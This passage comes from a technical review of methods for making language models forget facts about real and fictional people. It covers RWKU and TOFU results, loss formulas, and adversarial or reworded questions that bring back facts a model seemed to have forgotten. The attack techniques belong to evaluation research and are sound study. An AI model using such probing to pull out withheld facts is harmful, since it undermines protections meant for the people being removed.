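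For the 20 invented authors, the researchers could compare the generated questions with the 400 question-answer pairs the model had learned. Before the consistency check, CONFS produced 757 questions, of which 23% matched a true pair. The check cut the set to 300 and raised that share to 43%, while the questions still recovered about 38% of the true pairs. RWKU's procedure produced 4,000 questions and recovered 16% of the true pairs. The matching was strict, and for more than half of the true pairs that CONFS missed, its questions contained part of the answer. Still, over half of the questions CONFS selected for forgetting did not match any training pair.

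CONFS worked well in spite of that. Under gradient ascent, it lowered ROUGE-L recall on the forgotten authors to 0.37 and kept recall on the others at 0.85. Using the true training pairs gave 0.54 on the forgotten authors and 0.57 on the others. The true pairs should have been the ideal forget set, so agreement with them can't be the only thing that matters. The difference in size, 300 questions against 400, may have contributed.

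Real people are the more important test here. Kim and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on the first ten people in RWKU, one at a time, and compared CONFS with the forget set from RWKU's procedure. These are again ROUGE-L scores out of 100:

| Method | Forget set | Fill-in-the-blank | Plain questions | Adversarial questions | Neighbours, fill-in-the-blank | Neighbours, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
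| Before unlearning | None | 47.5 | 52.1 | 61.5 | 56.9 | 52.3 |
| Gradient ascent | RWKU | 10.9 | 6.5 | 10.4 | 37.1 | 34.7 |
| | CONFS | 10.6 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 37.6 | 35.4 |
| NPO | RWKU | 9.2 | 8.0 | 14.7 | 34.2 | 35.0 |
| | CONFS | 8.7 | 8.0 | 14.4 | 34.2 | 35.5 |
| Rejection tuning | RWKU | 45.4 | 52.5 | 57.6 | 57.3 | 52.9 |
| | CONFS | 43.3 | 36.8 | 50.2 | 57.3 | 48.8 |

Kim and colleagues write that CONFS consistently outperforms the RWKU set. But for gradient ascent and NPO, no difference in the table exceeds 0.7 points. Differences that small on ten people could easily be noise, and the researchers report repeated runs for their other datasets but not for this one.

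Only rejection tuning shows a clear gain, and most of it is on plain questions. The gain may have more to do with the form of the questions than with what the model knows, because CONFS trains the model to decline short factual questions and RWKU tests it on the same kind. The model also became worse at answering plain questions about the neighbours.

The mismatch problem may be smaller for celebrities. A model trained on 20 facts about an invented author will soon start making things up when asked for more, but it can generate many facts about Trump before it runs out. The ten-person result is consistent with this but isn't a strong test. Gradient ascent and NPO had already pushed the target scores close to zero and cut the neighbour scores by about a third, which left little room for a better forget set to show an advantage.

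### How much of the person must the text cover?

If forgetting doesn't spread from one fact to another, removing a whole person requires a forget set that covers nearly everything the model knows about them. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* by removing 20 of the fictional authors in TOFU, one at a time. They had Llama 2 7B write questions about each author, answer them and judge each answer five times, and they kept only the answers that passed every time. This gave 20 question-answer pairs for each author to compare with the 20 true ones.

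To measure coverage, they matched each self-written pair to the true pair closest in meaning. Each true pair received the score of its best match, between 0 and 1, or 0 if it had no match. Coverage was the average score over all 20 true pairs. The self-written sets scored only 0.31.

With NPO and a retain set, training on the true pairs lowered the average probability of the true answers from 0.99 to 0.03, while training on the self-written pairs lowered it only to 0.51. Plain gradient ascent on the self-written pairs lowered it to 0.04, but the same run also cut the probability of correct answers about other invented authors to 0.48. The drop is therefore little evidence that forgetting some facts about an author spread to other facts about the same author.

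Ma and colleagues then replaced a quarter, half, three quarters and finally all of the self-written pairs with true ones, keeping the total at 20. Coverage rose to 0.45, 0.60, 0.79 and 1. With most methods, the model forgot more at each stage and its other abilities changed little. Generating more questions was a poor alternative. Going from 10 questions to 40 raised coverage from 0.21 to 0.41 and took about 36 rounds of prompting instead of one. The larger sets improved forgetting but damaged the model's other abilities, except when the method trained the model to refuse.

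However, some of the improvement in the replacement experiment may come from matching the wording, because the true pairs contain the missing facts in the exact words that the model learned and that the researchers later tested. Ma and colleagues also did not vary coverage for real people. In their one experiment on celebrities, the forget set and the test questions were the same, so coverage was complete by design.

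*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) measures how well the model's own list of facts about the target covers those it could recall before unlearning. Suggesting relevant types of relation to the model as it wrote the list raised coverage to nearly 90%. After unlearning, accuracy on the target was zero with or without these suggestions, but the fuller list did less damage to other knowledge.

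In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the forget set for RWKU's real people but kept the unlearning method fixed. They asked the model about each person many times, kept the names and events that recurred, and asked about each of those in turn. They then had the model use the resulting network of associations to write questions whose answer is always the target person, such as which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014.

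With NPO, this forget set cut the score on RWKU's forget probes from 67.8 to 33.0, while questions that the model wrote without such a network did not lower it (68.4). But the network-based set also cut the neighbour score from 69.0 to 40.4 and the general trivia score from 40.6 to 16.6. With gradient ascent, the network-based set lowered the forget score to 53.7, compared with 59.6 for questions that GPT-4 had written from Wikipedia, and both left the neighbour score at 63.8. However, the network-based set also lowered the trivia score more, to 29.6 compared with 36.8.

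## How do the unlearning methods work, and how much do they remove?

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model on the forget set, but with a different loss from ordinary training. Let $p_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives to a text $y$ after a prompt $x$, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability after the weights have changed to $\theta$. For example, $x$ can be a question about Stephen King and $y$ its answer, or $y$ can be a passage from a biography, in which case $x$ can be empty. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which makes $y$ more probable.

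When Jin and colleagues introduced RWKU in 2024, they compared six methods, four of which change the model's weights. Later papers measure new methods against most of the six.

### Making the true text less probable

Gradient ascent minimizes the opposite of the ordinary loss, averaged over the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

A logarithm has no lower limit, so the loss can keep falling even after the model has stopped giving "Portland" as King's birthplace. It can fall further if "Portland" becomes a thousand times less probable, and then a million times. For a single word with probability $p$, the gradient on the word's own score is proportional to $1 - p$, so it is strongest when the word is already improbable. Each step also changes weights that the model uses for other text, and after enough steps the model stops producing sensible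 language, which researchers call collapse.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) puts a brake on the process. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The ratio $r$ starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. To see the brake, take the gradient for one item in the forget set. By the chain rule,

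$$\nabla_\theta\, \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right) = \frac{2\,r^{\beta-1}}{1 + r^{\beta}}\,\nabla_\theta r$$

Since $p_0$ is fixed, $\nabla_\theta r = r\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, and so

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The gradient of gradient ascent is the same expression without the fraction, so NPO is gradient ascent with a weight of $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$ on each item. With $\beta = 1$, the weight starts at 1, when $r = 1$. If the probability of "Portland" falls from 0.8 to 0.008, then $r = 0.01$ and the weight is $0.02/1.01$, or about 0.02. That fact's gradient is about a fiftieth of its size under gradient ascent, while a fact the model still holds keeps a weight near 1. This delays collapse because facts the model has already forgotten contribute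 little to further updates. Collapse can still happen because the weight never reaches zero and a large forget set will contain items the model is slow to forget, which keep changing its parameters.

How quickly the weight falls as $r$ shrinks depends on $\beta$. Liu, Zhu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 in their experiments on RETURN. With that setting, the weight is still 0.77 at $r = 0.01$ and reaches 0.02 only when $r$ is $10^{-20}$. Because $r$ compares the probabilities of whole texts, it reaches $10^{-20}$ for a 100-word passage when each word's probability falls to about 63% of its original value.

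The same experiments show a tradeoff between forgetting the chosen people and preserving other knowledge. The researchers had Llama 3 8B forget a tenth of their 466 well-known people at once, with no retain set. Gradient ascent left the model producing meaningless text. NPO preserved 85% of its accuracy on other people but removed only 16% of its accuracy on the people it was supposed to forget.

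### Giving the model something else to say

Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes from work on fitting models to human preferences, and it needs pairs of texts. Jin and colleagues used a biography the model had written from memory as the text to avoid, $y^-$, and a description of the same person that the model had made up on request as the text to prefer, $y^+$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

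where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. It falls as the invented text gains probability relative to the true one. Dropping the first term and multiplying by $2/\beta$ gives exactly the NPO loss, because $-\log\sigma(-\beta\log r) = \log(1+r^\beta)$. NPO is DPO with only the negative half.

Because DPO depends only on the gap between the two terms, a model can satisfy it by making the fiction much more probable and the truth only slightly less so. This may be one reason models forgot less with DPO than with NPO in the RWKU experiments. Liu, Zhu and colleagues instead use DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred text, so results labeled DPO can come from models trained to give false information about a person or from models trained to say they don't know.

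Rejection tuning keeps the ordinary loss and changes the answer. For RWKU, the model wrote questions about the target, and the researchers replaced its answers with "I do not know the answer":

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y^{\text{idk}} \mid x)\right]$$

The true answer doesn't appear in this loss. Its probability after the question falls only because the probabilities of all possible answers have to sum to one, and nothing directly lowers its probability in other contexts. On Llama 3, rejection tuning cut the score on plain questions from 76.4 to 13.4, but the score on fill-in-the-blank questions fell only from 85.9 to 72.7.

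### Leaving the weights as they are

Telling the model to feign ignorance, as in the Mark Cuban example, requires no training. The model's answers follow $p_0(y \mid \text{instruction}, x)$ instead of $p_0(y \mid x)$. This works only as well as the model follows instructions, and anyone who can run the model without the instruction gets the original model.

The other method without training steers the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every word as the model processes a text. Jin and colleagues prompted the model with keywords for an expert and with keywords for a novice, and recorded the activations each time. From these they calculated a vector that stands for the absence of knowledge about the target, and they used it to shift the activations while the model answered questions. In its simplest form, steering of this kind replaces the activations $h$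 at a layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha\left(\bar{h}_{\text{novice}} - \bar{h}_{\text{expert}}\right)$$

where the bars denote averages and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $\alpha$ is small the facts still come through, and if it is large the shift disturbs answers on other subjects too.

### The scores from 2024

The overall forget scores below are again ROUGE-L recall out of 100, averaged over 100 people, so lower scores mean more forgetting.

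| Method | Llama 3 8B | Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.6 | 51.8 |
| Instruction to feign ignorance | 12.8 | 36.0 |
| Steering of activations | 34.8 | not tested |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 41.9 | 21.6 |
| Gradient ascent, low-rank | 61.3 | 44.8 |
| DPO towards invented facts, all weights | 41.9 | 26.6 |
| DPO towards invented facts, low-rank | 69.5 | 50.3 |
| NPO, all weights | 26.2 | 23.8 |
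| NPO, low-rank | 69.7 | not tested |
| Rejection tuning, all weights | 33.1 | 51.7 |
| Rejection tuning, low-rank | 60.5 | not tested |

The instruction gives the lowest score on Llama 3, although it removes nothing from the model. On Phi-3, it lowered the overall score by nearly a third, from 51.8 to 36.0, and only the fill-in-the-blank score hardly changed (47.1 to 45.2). Jin and colleagues understate this drop when they write that the instruction had "almost no effect" on Phi-3 because that model follows instructions less well.

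Of the methods that change the weights, NPO removed the most from Llama 3, and gradient ascent removed slightly more than NPO from Phi-3. Rejection tuning more than halved the score on Llama 3 but left it unchanged on Phi-3. The methods therefore ranked differently on the two models, even though the laboratory, the people and the questions were the same. The scores don't measure damage to other knowledge, which varied a great deal between methods.

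The low-rank rows refer to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes each large table of weights $W$ and trains a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With an inner dimension of 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. In RWKU, NPO removed much less knowledge with low-rank training. It lowered Llama 3's score only to 69.7, compared with 26.2 when it could change every weight. Low-rank training also did less harm to neighboring knowledge, which suggests that it mostly just changed the model less. The experiment doesn't show whether a longer or more aggressive low-rank run would have removed as much as full training.

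Jin and colleagues also tried training only four adjacent layers of Llama 3 at a time, with the rest of its 32 layers frozen. Training the early layers gave better forgetting, with no effect on neighboring knowledge. They suggest that the early layers may store more of the facts, or that training them may distort the meaning of words connected with the target before the later layers use them. In the second case, the later layers could still contain the facts even though the model can no longer retrieve them.

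### Refusing by name

The reply "I do not know the answer" is the same whoever the question is about, so it doesn't indicate whose facts the model should withhold. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 on such replies without a retain set, the model ended up refusing to answer questions about almost everyone.

Their alternative, the Name-Aware Unlearning Framework (NAUF), puts the name into the refusal, as in "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about NAME." GPT-4 wrote 100 such templates. NAUF also creates extra training questions by swapping names. A question about Robert Burns's nationality becomes one about the nationality of Darrell Hammond, who is in the forget set, and the answer becomes a refusal that names Hammond. For people in the retain set, the researchers also swap in names but use the original model's answers. The model is therefore trained on similar questions, and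 only the name distinguishes those it should refuse from those it should answer.

They combined each method with one of two ways of training on the retain set. One is ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers. The other penalizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new predictions and the original ones. For two sets of probabilities $q$ and $p$,

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

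which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ. In the results below, the forget score is the percentage of accuracy lost on the people to forget, and the retain score is the percentage kept on everyone else.

| Method | Training on the retain set | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | None | 96.5 | 3.2 |
| | Correct answers | 89.7 | 60.6 |
| | Original predictions | 96.2 | 52.0 |
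| NAUF | None | 100.0 | 0.1 |
| | Correct answers | 81.1 | 76.3 |
| | Original predictions | 93.7 | 67.8 |
| NPO | Correct answers | 33.3 | 80.8 |
| | Original predictions | 30.3 | 87.6 |

Without a retain set, including the person's name in the refusal made no difference, and the model refused to answer questions about everybody. With a retain set, NAUF produced less forgetting but clearly better results on the people the model was meant to remember. But even with the gentler version of NAUF, the model lost almost a quarter of its accuracy on people with no particular connection to the targets.

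The researchers also varied the number of people to forget. When the forget set contained only 1% of the 466 people, the retain score of NAUF with the KL penalty fell to 28.5. The researchers had limited the retain examples in each pass to the number of forget examples, so the model trained on very few people it should still answer questions about. This would matter to anyone using NAUF to remove a single celebrity, and the obvious remedy is to use more retain examples.

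### Learning whom to refuse by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses this to train the model to distinguish more precisely between questions it should refuse and questions it should answer.

They begin with a short round of rejection tuning, because a model that never refuses gives the program no refusals to reward. Then they mix questions about the target with "boundary" questions, for which an OpenAI model replaces the target with someone else, such as J.K. Rowling for Stephen King. The reward for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

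$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[y \text{ is a refusal}] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[y \text{ names the target}] & \text{target questions} \\[4pt] \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[y \text{ is not a refusal}] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[\text{ROUGE-L}(y, y_0) > \tau] & \text{boundary questions} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, $y_0$ is the original model's answer and $\tau$ is a threshold.

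On RWKU with Llama 3 8B, rejection tuning alone lowered the forget score from 76.9 to 57.1. Adding reinforcement learning lowered it to between 22.6 and 27.7, depending on which of three standard algorithms was used, but the neighbour score also fell, from 87.6 to between 64.2 and 73.9. Reinforcement learning alone lowered the forget score only to 71.4, so both stages were necessary. Replacing the boundary questions with questions about a different RWKU target gave an even lower forget score of 19.9, but the neighbour score dropped to 23.6, so the model was refusing far too many questions.

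Rewarding refusals that name the target can make a model appear to remember more on RWKU. The reference answer to a reverse query is the target's name, so a model that declines to discuss Stephen King by name gets full marks for knowing the answer. This could partly explain why one version scores 38.3 on adversarial questions, which include the reverse queries, and 16.8 on plain ones. NAUF's refusals would have the same problem on RWKU.

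*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) introduces PURGE, which instead rewards the model for avoiding particular words. GPT-4 extracts names and terms describing that person from the model's answers about them. The researchers check the list and keep the 50 most descriptive. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it contains none of the 50 and 0 if it contains any.

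The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), draws several answers to the same question and compares each one with the rest:

$$A = \frac{\varphi - \mu}{s + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one answer in a group of four avoids the forbidden terms, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. That answer gets $A \approx 1.73$ and the other three get about $-0.58$ each, so training makes the successful answer more probable and the others less probable. If all four mention King's novels, every $A$ is zero and the question provides no reward signal. A KL penalty keeps the model from drifting far from a reference copy.

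PURGE removed relatively little. On Phi-3 Mini, the fill-in-the-blank score fell from 48.3 to 42.8, plain questions from 52.3 to 42.2 and adversarial questions from 60.1 to 48.1. NPO removed more, lowering the same scores to 29.6, 25.7 and 36.9. Zaradoukas and colleagues attribute the gap to NPO's larger forget set, which had about 22 times as much text per person. They also acknowledge that the reward checks only surface wording, so a model could earn it by describing *Carrie* without giving the title.

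The paper proves that the rate at which the model uses forbidden terms shrinks geometrically in an idealized case. Under the conditions the paper describes as realistic, the proof guarantees only that the model uses those terms no more often than the original did, which would also be true of a model that had forgotten nothing.

### Copying an altered version of the original

Four other methods train the model to match predictions $q$ that come from the original model with something changed. In most of them, the loss is $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$, averaged over the positions in a text. Unlike gradient ascent, this training has a definite end point, because the loss is zero once the model's predictions match $q$. The methods differ in how they make $q$.

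The oldest idea is to change the name. In *Who's Harry Potter*, from 2023, Eldan and Russinovich replaced Harry Potter with a generic name, recorded what the model predicted next, and trained it to make the same predictions after the original name. Liu, Zhang and colleagues revised this for real people. To forget the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, they take a sentence such as "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in" and ask what the original model would predict for someone else, say a little-known Paul Marston. Their version averages over $N$ substitutes:

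$$q(\cdot \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Back}_i\Big[p_0\big(\cdot \mid x_{c \to c_i},\, I_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_{c \to c_i}$ is the text with the target's name $c$ replaced by the substitute $c_i$. The instruction $I_i$ prompts the model to use its information about the substitute, which helps when the text contains facts that conflict with the new name, such as "Alan Turing was born in 1819". The last operation, $\mathrm{Back}_i$, moves any probability on the substitute's name to the target's name. Without it, the trained model can start a paragraph about Wattenbach and switch to another person partway through.

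With 20 substitutes and no retain set, Llama 2 7B responded to more than 90% of questions about the targets by indicating that it had no information, but these targets were lesser-known people from the Wikipedia Person Unlearning set. Passages about celebrities are full of clues to their identity besides their names. For example, changing the name in "Stephen King, author of *The Shining*, was born in" leaves a title that still points to King. The method relies on the instruction to override such clues.

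Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, change individual words in the prediction. They start from the observation that in a sentence like "Stephen King was born in Portland, Maine", the model finds "was" and "in" easy to predict and "Portland" harder. For each passage, they rank the positions by the probability the original model gave to the actual next word, and by default they treat the less probable half as the facts to forget. At those positions they set the probability of the actual word to zero and rescale the rest. At the others they keep the original predictions. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of positions to forget and $x_t$ the word at position $t$, then

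$$q_t(v) \propto \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t \in \mathcal{F} \text{ and } v = x_t \\ p_0(v \mid x_{<t}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A stronger variant also sets the probabilities of the most likely alternatives to zero, up to 90% of the total probability, so that the model doesn't switch to a paraphrase. SHRED uses the unaltered positions in place of a retain set.

On RWKU, SHRED lowered Llama 3's forget score from 80.1 to 27.7, while a composite of general-capability scores fell from 63.5 to 56.5. Another method in the same results, which Hu and colleagues call cross-entropy unlearning, did slightly better on both measures (26.5 and 58.2), although they describe SHRED as achieving the best balance on all four of their benchmarks. SHRED's advantage on RWKU is convenience, because unlike cross-entropy unlearning it doesn't need a retain set.

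SHRED's way of finding facts could work poorly for celebrities. The model predicts the best-known facts about a famous person most confidently, so some of them may be in the half that SHRED leaves alone, while an unusual adjective is in the half it changes. Forgetting the exact word also doesn't always remove the whole fact. One of TOFU's invented authors was born on June 9, 1951. When asked for this birth date, the model treated with SHRED answered March 25, 1951, which the researchers count as unlearned even though the year is right.

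In one comparison on TOFU, low-rank training made the model forget about as much as full training did, but left its utility score about 8 points lower. In the 2024 RWKU experiments, low-rank training caused less forgetting and less damage than full training, so its effect seems to depend on the unlearning method.

In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) get their altered predictions by blurring the original model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word's processing draws on every earlier word. They add a temperature $\tau$ to the usual formula:

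$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V;\tau) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\tau\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^\top$ gives each earlier word a relevance score, the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and $V$ holds the information to combine. The constant $d_k$ is the size of the vectors in $K$. Setting $\tau = 1$ leaves the weights unchanged. If two earlier words have scaled scores of 4 and 0, their weights are 0.98 and 0.02 at $\tau = 1$, and 0.88 and 0.12 at $\tau = 2$. The idea is that recalling a fact requires close attention to particular words, such as a name, while grammar doesn't. On answers about the fictitious authors in TOFU, raising $\tau$ lowered the probability of factual words much more than that of words like "is" and "the".

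Blurring attention in only layers 6 to 8 worked almost as well on TOFU as blurring it in all layers. This agrees with the early-layer result on RWKU. It also fits the explanation that training early layers disrupts how the model retrieves a fact, since blurring attention changes how the model looks up information.

For real people, Zare Zade and colleagues used their own group of individuals whom the model knew well, not RWKU. Their forgetting score, which combines five measures and where higher is better, rose from 36.8 to 79.6, while a similar score for knowledge about comparable people fell from 61.4 to 55.8. Preference training towards refusals scored higher on forgetting, at 83.5, but only 3.3 on knowledge about comparable people.

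Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, work with models that do not write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer in which every position is blank, predicts all the blanks at once, fills in some of them, and repeats. The altered predictions here are those the original model makes when it can see the partly filled answer $y_t$ but not the question. With $m$ for the hidden question, the loss at each blank is

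$$\text{KL}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_t)\;\Big\|\;\tfrac{1}{Z}\,p_0(\cdot \mid m, y_t)^{\tau}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If the answer so far reads "The author's full name is", the model can tell without the question that a name should follow, but not whose. The constant $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the model has to match the predictions made without the question, and at 0 it has to treat every word as equally likely.

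With $\tau = 0.5$ and a retain set, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B's ROUGE-L recall fell from 0.88 to 0.10 on TOFU's forgotten authors and from 0.87 to 0.85 on the other authors. Lee and colleagues also applied the method without a retain set to the first ten people in RWKU, using LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and they report strong unlearning compared with existing methods. They justify the loss by treating unlearning as the reversal of a shift that fine-tuning produced. That describes TOFU well, but a model learned about RWKU's celebrities in pretraining, so only the results support the method there.

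### Why the scores do not line up

Several of these papers used the same questions and the same base model, so it is tempting to rank their methods. Two old methods show why that would be a mistake. These are their overall forget scores on RWKU with Llama 3 8B, according to three papers:

| Source | Before | Gradient ascent | NPO | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 79.6 | 41.9 | 26.2 | 100 people, one at a time |
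| Zhang and colleagues | 76.9 | 68.4 | 40.3 | One target at a time |
| Hu and colleagues | 80.1 | 8.1 | 50.6 | One forget set covering all 200 people; a retain set for NPO |

Gradient ascent's scores range from 8 to 68, and the 8 came with a collapse in general capability. These differences are much larger than those between the new methods. RULE's scores of 22.6 to 27.7 and SHRED's 27.7 are far better than NPO's in the same papers, but about the same as the 26.2 NPO reached in 2024. The new methods may well be better at sparing other knowledge, but the published scores don't show that they remove more about the target than a well-tuned run of NPO.

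The 2024 overall score also weights each level roughly by its number of questions, more than half of which are adversarial across the whole set, while Zhang and colleagues weight the three levels equally. Weighted by number of questions, RULE's 22.6 would be about 26 and its 27.7 would be about 31.

PURGE's scores come from Phi-3 Mini, which started with much less knowledge of the targets, so they can't go in the same ranking either. Results on Phi-3 also disagree with each other. Gradient ascent more than halved the model's overall score in 2024, but in tests by Zaradoukas and colleagues it lowered the score on plain questions only from 52.3 to 48.8. They write that they used the default settings, yet even low-rank training had a larger effect in the original experiments.

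Scores are also less reliable when fewer people are tested. Kim and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, tested the first ten people in RWKU instead of 100. Zaradoukas and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 21 points for NPO's fill-in-the-blank score across their runs, one for each person. With that much variation, an average over ten people has a standard error of nearly 7 points, against about 2 for 100 people. Two methods tested on the same ten people are easier to compare, because a person who is hard to forget raises both scores. But a ten-person score in one paper and a 100-person score in another could differ by several points only because of who was tested.

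All of these experiments used models with about 8 billion weights or fewer. Zaradoukas and colleagues applied PURGE to versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights, and the larger versions still answered more questions about the targets afterwards. They conclude that unlearning is harder in larger models, though larger models can usually answer more questions about a celebrity before unlearning too.

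## Which questions bring back facts that seemed forgotten?

Whether a model seems to have forgotten Stephen King depends a lot on how someone asks about him. The overall scores from the 2024 RWKU experiments combine three kinds of question, which obscures large differences between them. The separate ROUGE-L scores for Llama 3 8B are below. The four methods that train the model changed all of its weights.

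| Method | Fill-in-the-blank | Plain questions | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| Instruction to feign ignorance | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 |
| Steering of activations | 29.8 | 33.6 | 37.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 |
| DPO towards invented facts | 46.3 | 38.5 | 41.6 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 |
| Rejection tuning | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 |

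The original model already did better on fill-in-the-blank questions, so we compare the percentage of its original score that remained after unlearning. DPO left about half on every kind of question. Gradient ascent left 60% on adversarial questions and 41% on plain ones. The gap was widest for rejection tuning, which left 85% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 18% on plain ones. Of the four methods that change the weights, rejection tuning seems to remove the most on plain questions and the least on fill-in-the-blank ones.

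### Why refusals don't carry over

The rejection-tuning examples that Jin and colleagues print for King are all full questions, such as one about the fictional Maine town in many of his stories, with replies like "I'm not sure." Training on these pairs makes the opening words of a refusal likely after a question, and once the model has started to refuse, it doesn't reach the fact. A fill-in-the-blank item instead comes with an instruction to complete a blank, and its sentence resembles the encyclopedia text from which the model probably learned the fact. Since the training never directly penalizes the true answer, it does little to stop the model from writing "Portland" there.

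The model also refused some plain questions about other people, as we would expect if it had partly learned to refuse a form of question. On plain questions about neighbours, the score fell from 85.3 to 45.6, while on fill-in-the-blank questions it fell only from 95.6 to 86.9. After rejection tuning on Taylor Swift, the model declined to name the first solo album of another singer, Zayn Malik. After the same tuning on Marlon Brando, it still filled in *One-Eyed Jacks*, the 1961 film that Brando directed. The form of the question matters at least as much as the person, though the model did refuse far more plain questions about targets than about neighbours.

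*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) tested this on 200 famous people with two further forms of question. Multiple-choice questions covered the same facts as the blanks but asked for a letter, and spelling questions covered the same facts as the plain questions but asked for the answer one character at a time. The researchers measured the probability of the correct answer instead of scoring what the model wrote. The table gives the percentage by which that probability fell on Llama 3 8B.

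| Method | Plain questions | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 49 | 20 | 15 |
| NPO | 47 | 53 | 20 | 17 |
| Rejection tuning | 58 | 34 | 6 | 19 |
| DPO towards refusals | 49 | 27 | 4 | 12 |

Gradient ascent and NPO train on passages instead of question-answer pairs, which probably explains why they work about equally well on plain questions and fill-in-the-blank questions. But they work much less well when the answer is a letter or a string of characters. Ye and colleagues argue that these methods make "1947" improbable near King's name without affecting "A", the label that stands for 1947 in a multiple-choice question.

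Part of the multiple-choice gap arises because those probabilities had less room to fall. Chance is about 25% with four options, so the probability of the right letter, originally 71%, could fall to chance with a relative drop of only about 65%. Gradient ascent left it at 57%, though, well above chance. The spelling results are also less clear on Mistral 7B. NPO cut the probability of spelled answers by 80% for the targets but also by 72% for other subjects, so most of the apparent forgetting was general damage.

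### Nine ways of pressing the question

Together, RWKU's nine categories of adversarial question test whether a refusal holds under pressure, whether related facts help the model remember, whether forgetting depends on particular words, and whether the model can still recognize a fact or recall it in reverse. Jin and colleagues found that four categories drew out the most: requests before the question, affirmative phrases after it, multiple choice and reverse queries. Multiple-choice questions include the answer, so the model may sometimes be guessing. Guessing is less likely to explain the effect of adding a friendly remark. When a user praised the lyrics of "You Oughta Know" and then asked who the artist was, models treated with gradient ascent and with rejection tuning both named Alanis Morissette, whom they were supposed to have forgotten.

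Among the methods that change the weights, rejection tuning resisted the adversarial questions best, with NPO close behind. But rejection tuning trains the model to refuse questions, and most of the adversarial prompts are questions. After rejection tuning, the model scored more than three times as high on ordinary fill-in-the-blank prompts as on the whole adversarial set.

The word "resisted" can also mean very little. Zaradoukas and colleagues describe PURGE, their reinforcement learning method, as robust against eight of the nine categories, meaning that it scored lower than the original model in those eight. Its average adversarial score fell by only a fifth.

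Rewording a question can recover more facts than asking one designed as an attack. *Unlearning That Lasts* used nine paraphrases of each RWKU question and also asked them after three unrelated questions with answers, to encourage the model to keep answering. It counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. Under this rule, measured accuracy on plain questions rose by 6% to 28% for unlearned Phi-3 models, depending on the method, and by 17% for the original model. This approach also recovered more facts than RWKU's own adversarial questions did.

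The researchers tried to make the model forget ten people at once. The original model could produce 91% of the fill-in-the-blank facts and 79% of the plain ones under at least one wording. After NPO, it could still produce 55% and 50%. After rejection tuning, it could produce 89% and 75%. Rejection tuning had also hardly affected Phi-3 in 2024.

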